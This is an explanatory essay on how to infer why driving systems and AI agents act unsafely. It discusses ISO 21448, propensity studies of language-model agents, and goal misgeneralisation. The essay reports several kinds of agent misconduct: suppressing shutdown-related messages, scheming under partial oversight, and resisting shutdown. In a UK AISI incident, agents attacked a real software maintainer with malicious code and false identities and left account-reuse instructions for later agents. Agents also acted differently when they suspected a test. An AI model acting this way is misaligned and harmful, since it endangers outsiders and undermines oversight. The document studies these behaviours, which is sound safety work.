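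Opening an investigation is also a smaller step than ordering a recall, so weaker evidence can justify it. The regulator can ask the manufacturer for data that public crash reports lack, such as other incidents in similar conditions and changes to the software. An experiment could then vary visibility while keeping the road and traffic the same. It would still have to account for the driver, who must supervise this software at all times. A crash in fog could mean that the software failed to slow down, that it warned the driver too late, or that the driver did not react to a timely warning.

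### What ISO 21448 asks of a manufacturer

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. The standard calls this field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun.

In the standard, a triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition does this by exposing a weakness in the system's specification or performance. In the example, the low sun is the triggering condition, the camera's limited ability to handle glare is the weakness, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour.

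A triggering condition is defined causally, so a correlation in crash records can only suggest one. Records of the taxiing aircraft, for example, would have suggested the time of day rather than the shadow.

Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, describe how a draft of the standard divides driving scenarios:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
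|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The standard requires the manufacturer to evaluate known hazardous scenarios and make them improbable enough for the risk to be acceptable. The manufacturer must do the same for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet, and argue that the remaining risk from both is sufficiently low. The standard doesn't require proof that the car is safe in every condition.

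Exposure also matters, because a triggering condition that causes a failure once in 100 encounters may be tolerable if a car meets it once in its lifetime, but not if it meets it every evening. Crash reports can reveal a scenario that the manufacturer had overlooked, but they can't show how many such scenarios remain. For that, the manufacturer needs records of ordinary driving, including uneventful trips.

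Yang and colleagues apply STPA to an automated system for motorway driving, and their diagram shows why a crash record is hard to trace to a learned policy. A strategic controller sets the goal of the trip, a tactical controller chooses manoeuvres, and an operational controller steers and brakes to follow the planned path. Separate components combine the sensor readings and locate the car on a map. Some of these parts may be neural networks and others hand-written software. If such a car crashes at dusk, the fault may lie in a network that missed a pedestrian, a planning rule that allowed too high a speed, or brakes that responded too slowly. Public crash data combine systems from several companies and several years of software updates, so even a reliable correlation between crashes and dusk may not hold for any single policy.

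## Does the method work for language-model agents?

Researchers can choose almost everything a language-model agent observes, whereas they can't choose the light or traffic in a road crash. Such an agent is a language model that uses tools. It reads and writes text, and software carries out the commands it writes, such as sending an email or running a program. Its environment consists of a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys it), a user's request, and the documents and tool results that arrive while it works.

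For a language-model agent, an environmental condition is a describable fact about the text the agent receives. For example, an email may reveal that the company has just abandoned the goal given in the system prompt, or the user may mention that somebody will check the agent's work. A tester can set such a condition by editing a few lines and leaving the rest unchanged. The tester also knows exactly what input reached the policy, whereas in the tests of a robot arm in a dark room, testers had to work this out from recorded video. However, the tester doesn't know how the model interprets the edited lines.

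### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models from four companies, varying 12 conditions that they call factors. They counted unsanctioned behaviour, in which an agent acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

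The 11 scenarios are variations on six situations, mostly in offices. In one, the agent picks out important messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the agent. Suppressing that message counts as unsanctioned behavior. In another, the agent filters spam and may wrongly discard a security alert about an AI. Failing to act can also count, as when the agent doesn't send an email its user asked for.

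| Factor | What the researchers varied | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the agent a goal | Strategic |
| Goal conflict | Whether the agent's goal clashes with those of the people around it | Strategic |
| Threat | Whether the agent faces replacement, a milder threat or none | Strategic |
| Oversight | Whether somebody will apparently review its actions | Strategic |
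| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything | Strategic |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly see its written reasoning | Strategic |
| Instruction against misalignment | How firmly the prompt forbids acts that people would not want | Non-strategic |
| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | Non-strategic |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Non-strategic |
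| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Non-strategic |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | Non-strategic |
| Tag | The label that marks the agent's written reasoning | Non-strategic |

The strategic factors come from instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different goals tend to find the same means useful, such as staying in operation. A threat of replacement, unlike a change of date, gives an agent with a goal a reason to work against the people who plan to replace it. The researchers describe the division between strategic and other factors as a judgement call.

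For each run, the researchers drew the factors at random and independently of one another, so no factor could serve as a proxy for another. (A few factors didn't fit every scenario.) They collected 628,653 runs, which GPT-5 judged using a written description of the specific act in each scenario, such as suppressing a particular message. They revised these descriptions until GPT-5 rarely disagreed with the researchers.

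Even a correct judgement doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. In one scenario, the agent reviews test transcripts and should stop a product's release if any transcript shows cheating. Llama 3.3 70B recommended releasing the product in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. But many models often failed to read all the transcripts in this scenario, so some of these recommendations were probably careless rather than deliberate.

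### Why they studied changes in the rate

The same Llama model never misfiled the security alert in 3,538 runs of the spam scenario, so one model's rate can range from 0% to almost 100% depending on the scenario. The researchers also designed the scenarios to produce unsanctioned behaviour. Their first versions typically produced none, and they sometimes tried around a dozen modifications before any appeared. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use.

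A rate on its own also fits several explanations. An agent that interferes with its own shutdown may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario's writers may have found a text that could push a model into almost any behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues suggest varying whether the agent is under threat, because the threat has a special role only if the first explanation is right. A new model that interferes less may be less inclined to preserve itself, or just less inclined to disturb processes that people have set up. Comparing runs in which interference can change the outcome with runs in which it cannot would help to distinguish these two explanations.

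Comparisons can also mislead if the designers tuned the scenario on only one side. Suppose they write 20 versions of a scenario with a threat, run each 50 times, and the true rate of unsafe actions is 2% in every version. About four times out of five, at least one version will show unsafe actions in three or more runs, a rate of at least 6%. If they keep that version, delete the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat made no difference. Fresh runs with the threat would expose this error, but they would not help if the designers had adjusted other details of the scene to raise the rate in combination with the threat.

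To limit the problem, the researchers tested their changes on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors. This protection is incomplete because the sampling favoured combinations they expected to cause trouble. For instance, 75% of runs included a goal conflict, so the designers got more feedback about scenes with a conflict than about scenes without one.

### How large the effects were

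The statistical model is a logistic regression like the one for the invented drone, with a term for each factor:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, F₁ is the value of the first factor and c₁ is the regression coefficient for that value. When the researchers pool several models and scenarios, each model-scenario pair has its own b, so a scenario that leads every model to misbehave doesn't distort the estimated effects of the factors.

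Effects are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. The Bayesian analysis starts from a broad guess about each c, centred on zero, and updates it with the data. For each effect, it gives an average and a 95% interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the effect if the model and the starting guess are sound.

Four factors had the largest effects: goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misalignment and instructions about independence. The researchers also fitted the regression separately to each model in each scenario. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict made a clear difference, it raised unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Threats and reasoning privacy had less consistent effects, and oversight and efficacy had even less consistent ones. The name of the reasoning tag ideally should not matter,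 and it made almost no difference. However, a name that appears often in published alignment tests had a small effect on the most capable models.

Goal conflict had its largest effect in a scenario about buying computer chips. A director asks the agent to send an email opposing a purchase the company is about to make. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 1,326 of 2,498 runs, but almost never failed when there was no goal conflict. If three quarters of the 2,498 runs contained a conflict, as the sampling plan specified, the failure rate with a conflict was about 71% (95% interval roughly 69% to 73%).

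That is a huge effect, but Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues accept that the explanation may be benign. The model often asked the director to confirm before it sent anything, as a careful employee might on learning that the email went against company strategy. They repeated the analysis without the four scenarios where it is most debatable whether the agent did anything wrong, including this one. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly. The study's clearest trend, that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, therefore depends heavily on the chip scenario.

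To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then contribute 60 points when added first and 100 − 50 = 50 when added last. The average is 55 of the 100 points, so their share is 55%. In the real data, the strategic factors' share averaged slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. The share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

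The 12 factors also left much of the behaviour unexplained. For a few pairs of models and scenarios, the researchers repeated the same prompts 30 times to measure how much the text determined the outcome. A regression on the 12 factors and scenario-specific details captured, on average, roughly half of what was predictable from the text. The 12 factors alone often captured much less. In the review scenario, the random choice of transcripts, which neither regression included, strongly affected one model.

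### A second benchmark, and its filter

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, study scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They use 400 scenarios and vary four factors: a long-term goal, pressure to pursue it, hints on how to do so, and oversight. They tested five agents, including o1, o4-mini and Qwen models. All of these are well behind current models, and their tools returned simulated results. (The newest models in *Propensity Inference*, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current either.)

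Adding a long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor, which agrees with the larger study. Hints helped agents turn a plan into action. Qwen models schemed almost all the time after a light hint, while o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones. Oversight had mixed effects, and some of the closed models schemed more when the prompt said that people would monitor their actions but not their reasoning. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the agents may treat partial oversight as a constraint to plan around.

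The effect of goals may be smaller than it looks. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four trial agents schemed in it, and those trials already included a long-term goal and a light hint. Removing the goal afterwards therefore compares each scenario with a version that was selected because it produced scheming. But only one of the four agents had to scheme, so this selection probably can't explain a sharp rise in all five agents.

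The other reason is the judge, a language model that scores each run on several criteria. One is how far the agent's reasoning reflects objectives beyond the user's immediate task. An agent with no long-term goal has less opportunity to score on this criterion, so part of the effect may follow from how the criterion is defined. The judge's input also includes the system prompt, which reveals the condition being scored and could bias the result. The judge agrees well with human reviewers (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 91%), but reviewers who can see the same prompt could share that bias.

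### Were agents that resisted shutdown protecting themselves?

In 2025 researchers disagreed about a case very similar to the one Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues use as an example. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research gave agents a simple task and told them that a shutdown might interrupt it. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, they report that several models sometimes prevented the shutdown to finish the task, even when instructed to allow it. This happened in up to 97% of runs.

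In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that the agents resisted shutdown because of ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. The prompt told the agents to finish the task and to permit the shutdown, but didn't say which came first. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

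Palisade's researchers also varied the prompt. Resistance depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt told the agent to allow the shutdown, which fits the ambiguity explanation. But it also depended on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation, and models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. If ambiguity were the whole problem, we would expect models to obey more often when the instruction was there, since developers generally train them to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message.

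The DeepMind result shows that the missing priority helped cause resistance in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation that a clear order can override. Palisade's result on self-preservation doesn't establish such a tendency either, because language about a model's survival may also lead it to imitate a familiar science-fiction role. The broader evidence from *Propensity Inference* gives only modest support for the tendency, since threats changed behaviour less consistently than goal conflicts did.

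### An incident with real targets

Most of this evidence comes from fictional offices, but in July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test acted against real people. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

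Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent runs would be.

The records suggest some conditions that may have contributed, but they aren't enough to determine the effect of each. Every run had internet access and no filters, so there are no runs without those conditions to compare against. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt was not necessary for the behavior.

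Mythos 5 had also described the people it was targeting as simulated characters, which suggests that it attacked because it mistook real people for part of the exercise.

### Telling the agent that the target is real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with replays. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed wording that presented real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They ran the model from that point 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, with simulated tools and no internet access.

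Mythos 5's attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% Wilson interval 87% to 100%). But after about four additions, when asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, the agent continued in only 3 of 25 runs (95% interval 4% to 30%). So the agent responded to the summary, but much more to a prohibition than to facts about the target. The researchers kept the 16 facts in the summary, so these runs don't show whether the prohibition would have worked alone.

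The replays weaken the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. They leave at least three others open:

- The model's reasoning may favour conclusions that let it carry on with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues prefer this explanation. They found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.
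- Training may have taught the model to recognise harm when somebody asks about it, but not to act on this during a long and difficult task.
- The model may have treated the added facts as part of a fictional exercise, since the replay was in fact a simulation. The researchers doubt that this affected their main findings about Mythos 5.

Anthropic ran similar experiments on separate incidents in its own tests. It had first reported that its models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later called that claim too strong. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when the model stood down. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack significantly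 lowered its attack rate.

The replays also show that unsafe behavior depends on the model as well as the situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic reran the UK AISI transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

### One edit changes several things

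Testers find it hard to change only one thing when a condition is made of text. Turning off shadows in a flight simulator leaves the runway as it was, but adding a sentence to a prompt can supply a fact, imply an order and change the tone at once. In the chip scenario, the goal conflict gave the agent both a motive to obstruct the director and a legitimate reason to ask for confirmation. As with the time of day in the taxiing tests, the experiment alone doesn't show which of the two changed the behaviour.

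The amount of text describing each condition may also matter. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues often established goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs, but sometimes conveyed efficacy through a detail such as a meeting in the user's calendar. They found small effects of efficacy, which they take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But they acknowledge that the models may not have drawn the intended conclusion from such subtle cues. A fairer comparison would give each condition equal space and confirm, in separate runs, that the model understood it.

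Testers can also express one condition in many ways. If 20 differently worded threats all raise the rate, the cause is more likely to be the threat than the phrasing. *Propensity Inference* provides some evidence that phrasing matters little, since minor changes such as rewording the user's instructions had practically no effect. Details relevant to the task, such as whether a security alert looked theatrical, had large effects. This raises another problem, because a theatrical alert also looks like part of a test.

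### When the agent suspects a test

Testers do not directly set whether an agent believes it is being tested, and logs seldom record this belief. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues looked for signs of it in the written reasoning of models whose reasoning was available. Claude Opus 4.5 at least considered the possibility in 69% of the runs they checked in one office-email scenario, but in only 6% in the chip scenario. Within a scenario, adding a goal conflict changed the odds of such suspicion by a factor of up to about two.

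A goal conflict could therefore affect behaviour both directly and by making the agent suspicious, and the measured effect combines the two. In real use, the same conflict might arouse less suspicion, so its effect could be larger or smaller. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affects behaviour with the other factors held fixed, but their data didn't provide strong evidence.

If an agent thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may act more recklessly because nobody seems to be at risk, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test may instead understate the danger if the agent thinks somebody is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual.

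Both problems affect a larger test of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios that Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran after the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so the researchers can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently with real tools.

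It is also hard to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time. Either the model often suspected a test without writing it down, or the question prompted the idea.

Discarding every run in which the agent mentions a simulation would remove relevant evidence, because agents also mistake real settings for simulations. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, and Mythos 5 called its targets simulated while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore recommend treating unsafe actions as important evidence even when the agent says that nothing around it is real.

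## Can behaviour alone show why a policy acts as it does?

In the replays of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking when the summary identified its target as a real person, and mostly stopped when the summary also included an instruction not to attack. Whether these results explain why it attacked depends on what we mean by "why".

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, we explain an outcome by showing what would have changed it. The taxiing aircraft strayed in the afternoon but not when the researchers switched off shadows, so shadows explain the straying. On the mechanist account, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out in 2000, an explanation must identify the parts of a system, what each part does and how they produce the outcome together. The shadow is then only the start of an explanation, because nobody has shown how it led to a wrong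 estimate of the aircraft's position.

The history of scurvy supports both accounts. Ships' surgeons prevented the disease with lemon juice long before anyone had heard of vitamin C, so they didn't need to know the mechanism to act. But the Royal Navy later switched to lime juice that contained much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned. If the navy had known the mechanism, it could have worked out which changes of fruit mattered.

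Déletang and colleagues call their findings about agents in small mazes "mechanistic", and these findings are explanations in Woodward's sense. Such experiments can still narrow down the mechanism. Pushing the agents across the room showed which one kept the direction in its internal memory, but not how its network stored it.

### What tests leave open

Suppose one car's policy brakes for pedestrians and another's brakes for crossings. If every test has a pedestrian standing at a crossing, the two cars behave identically. Testing them with a pedestrian in the middle of a block, or with an empty crossing, would reveal the difference.

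Suppose the first car passes both new tests. It may brake for pedestrians, for any upright shape near the road, or for pedestrians only in daylight. A statue would test the second explanation, and a night drive would test the third. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation. Each test can rule out some explanations, but any finite set of tests leaves others.

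Many of those rival explanations are far-fetched, and analysts can dismiss some without a test. For example, a policy that receives only camera pictures can't follow a rule about Tuesdays unless the pictures reveal the day. Other rivals differ only in the computation inside the network, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. This may not matter to an interventionist, but it will matter to a mechanist, who wants to know which computation produced the action.

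Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows how a narrow set of tests can mislead. Two agents had to find a reward in a square room. One had trained with rewards anywhere in the room, the other only with rewards in the southern quarter. When tested with rewards in the southern quarter, they succeeded in 98.8% and 96.5% of runs respectively. When the researchers moved the reward, the first agent did as well as before, but the second succeeded in only 71% of runs with the reward in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

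Those figures don't show what went wrong. The second agent may have looked for the reward and lost its way, or it may have gone to the places where rewards used to be.

### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting sensibly. In goal misgeneralisation, it still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

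Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Both "move right" and "move to the wall" describe this behaviour, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right". But the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so anyone using it to infer the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

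Even "move right" is only an approximation. The agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence. "Move right" and "move away from the start" also predict the same behaviour on all these levels. A mirrored level, with the start on the right, could distinguish them.

Other agents learned other stand-ins for the goal:

- One agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (102 runs).
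- Another earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

More varied training often helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on where the cheese usually was.

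The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin to illustrate how a model can learn the wrong goal. Newer work studies when this happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training. It tests agents from each of more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 new environments. Analysts who know how a policy was trained can use that history to choose between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well.

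*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if two goals call for the same actions in every training environment but very different actions elsewhere. The proof assumes that the training method could return any capable agent that does well in training. It does not establish how often the agent ends up with the wrong goal.

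Analysts can choose tests more easily if they can read the policy. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy was a decision tree trained in a small grid world where the goal and a patch of lava stayed in place. The tree showed that the policy would solve only that layout, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava was moved. The study calls this goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition an agent that gets stuck looks more like a capability failure.

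### More information and worse driving

A policy trained by imitation can learn to rely on an effect of the expert's actions instead of their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who is already braking usually continues to brake, so the light predicts the next action well. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will therefore match the recordings closely. On the road, it fails to start braking because the light stays off until the brake is applied.

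A driving network that brakes in response to a dashboard light rather than a pedestrian shows causal confusion. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to respond to the pedestrian instead, and it drives better with less information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes causal confusion as a case of confounding, in which the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

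De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard thought experiment in video games and simple control tasks. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but also showed some of them the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Those networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on recordings they had not trained on, but scored fewer points when they played.

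De Haan and colleagues also cite results from an earlier driving study. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove 54% as far, needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, and the comparison doesn't show what in the path information made the driving worse. The game experiments are better evidence of the cause because the researchers added the misleading signal themselves.

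An analyst therefore has to let the policy drive to detect causal confusion. Checking the policy against recordings of an expert driving isn't enough, however many there are, because the expert is in control throughout. A more direct test would be to switch on the brake light in a picture of an empty road and see whether the policy brakes.

The remedy de Haan and colleagues propose also uses experiments. They train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then use trial runs or an expert's answers to find the subset that works best. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion, so the search has to be efficient. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues tested the method in simplified environments with the misleading signal added by hand.

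Researchers still treat causal confusion as a common problem. *GABRIL* (2025) reduces it by using records of where human experts looked during the task. Eye movements are evidence of what the experts responded to, which their actions alone may not reveal.

### A bad goal or bad planning?

A drone that hits a tree may have been trying to avoid it and planned badly, or it may have been pursuing something else, such as speed, and planned well. The coin experiment seems to settle this kind of question only because we assume that an agent that runs skilfully to the end of a level is pursuing something there.

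In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on such assumptions. They wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They divide a policy into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the skill, mistakes and biases. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly wants to find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

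Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy, π. Watching the agent for longer can't help identify its reward function, since the observer already knows what it would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this doesn't solve the problem. For every planner p they define an anti-planner −p, which does what p would do if the reward had the opposite sign:

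−p(R) = p(−R)

If we give the anti-planner the negated reward, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Here is an invented example for a drone with a tree ahead:

| Command | Reward for clearing the tree | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | −1 |
| Turn right | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fly straight on | −1 | 1 |

A planner that picks the action with the highest reward and an anti-planner that picks the action with the lowest negated reward both turn the drone left. In the first description, the drone is trying to clear the tree and succeeds. In the second, it is trying to hit the tree and fails as badly as possible. The second program is longer only by the instructions for two minus signs, so favouring shorter programs isn't a reliable way to choose between them.

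Other odd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that produce the policy. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this pair, a drone that turns and hits a tree is a perfect planner whose goal was to make exactly that turn. The pair adds very little to the policy itself, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy it has to produce.

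These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short, which seems a mild restriction. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any division people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones, since human judgements about bias are detailed and vary between cultures. The argument about anti-planners doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Both pairs produce the same policy, so they predict the same behaviour in every situation. But which pair is right matters if engineers improve the planning and leave the goal alone. Better planning should mean fewer crashes if the drone's goal is to clear trees, but could mean more if its goal is speed.

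To choose between the pairs, an observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour. For a neural policy, engineers have a good one because they know what training rewarded. That knowledge makes an anti-planner that tries to hit trees very implausible. It helps less in ruling out "move right", because pursuing that goal in training earned as much reward as pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues show how such an assumption can work in a small grid world. They treat every accessible square as a possible goal and compare two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it was heading, more or less efficiently, for one of those squares and one in which it was following some policy with no goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting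 point. The method can't find a goal that isn't on the list, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent plans optimally, observes everything and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design the agent's environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, so their goals are harder to identify from behaviour.

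*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that observers are often unsure of a model's beliefs as well as its goals. If we assume a dog wants unattended food, we can tell from its behaviour whether it has noticed any. We can't assume we know Mythos 5's goal. It may have believed the maintainer was simulated, or recognised a real person and attacked anyway, and the attack is consistent with either explanation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because any score reflects only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

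### Recovering a model of the world from choices

Two theorems seem to suggest that behaviour alone can show why a policy acts as it does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes the best choice, or nearly the best, under a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can almost always use its choices to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its performance.

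A simplified example shows how. Suppose a drone must choose between a short route, which is sometimes blocked, and a detour. It scores a point for taking the short route when it is open or the detour when it is blocked. An observer who doesn't know how often the route is blocked tells the drone that somebody will block it deliberately on a share q of flights, and raises q until the drone switches to the detour. If the switch comes at q = 28.6%, and b is the natural rate of blocking, then

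q + (1 − q) × b = 0.5

which gives b = 30%. The drone never reported this number, but it could not have switched at the right point without some equivalent of it. The proof uses many such switching points to work out which variables influence which, including variables that the agent can't observe.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, change the agent's goal instead of its environment. Their agent accepts instructions made up of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer offers it either-or goals. For example, it may satisfy the instruction by making a turn succeed at most 30 times in 100 or by making it succeed more often than that, and its first action shows which it has chosen. By changing the threshold, the observer can estimate the probability P that the turn succeeds. The error is at most

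√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 30%, n = 50 and δ = 10%, the error bound is about 10 percentage points. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer instructions. An observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that considers only the immediate result of each action, because such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

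Both theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent has a minimum level of competence. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can assume neither, so the theorems don't contradict their result. An analyst investigating unsafe actions often can't assume them either. The agent that ran past the coin was not close to the best possible score, and an observer who assumed it was trying to reach the coin would have drawn false conclusions from its route.

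A policy that acts unsafely in strong wind breaks the assumption of competence in the conditions that the analyst wants to understand. This may not rule out the method of Richens and colleagues, which they tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average. But the error could still be large in the conditions that matter for safety.

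For rare events, the possible error can be larger than the probability itself. If a gust makes a turn fail once in 1,000 times, then with the same n and δ the formula allows an error of about 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be capable without having learned such rare events at all.

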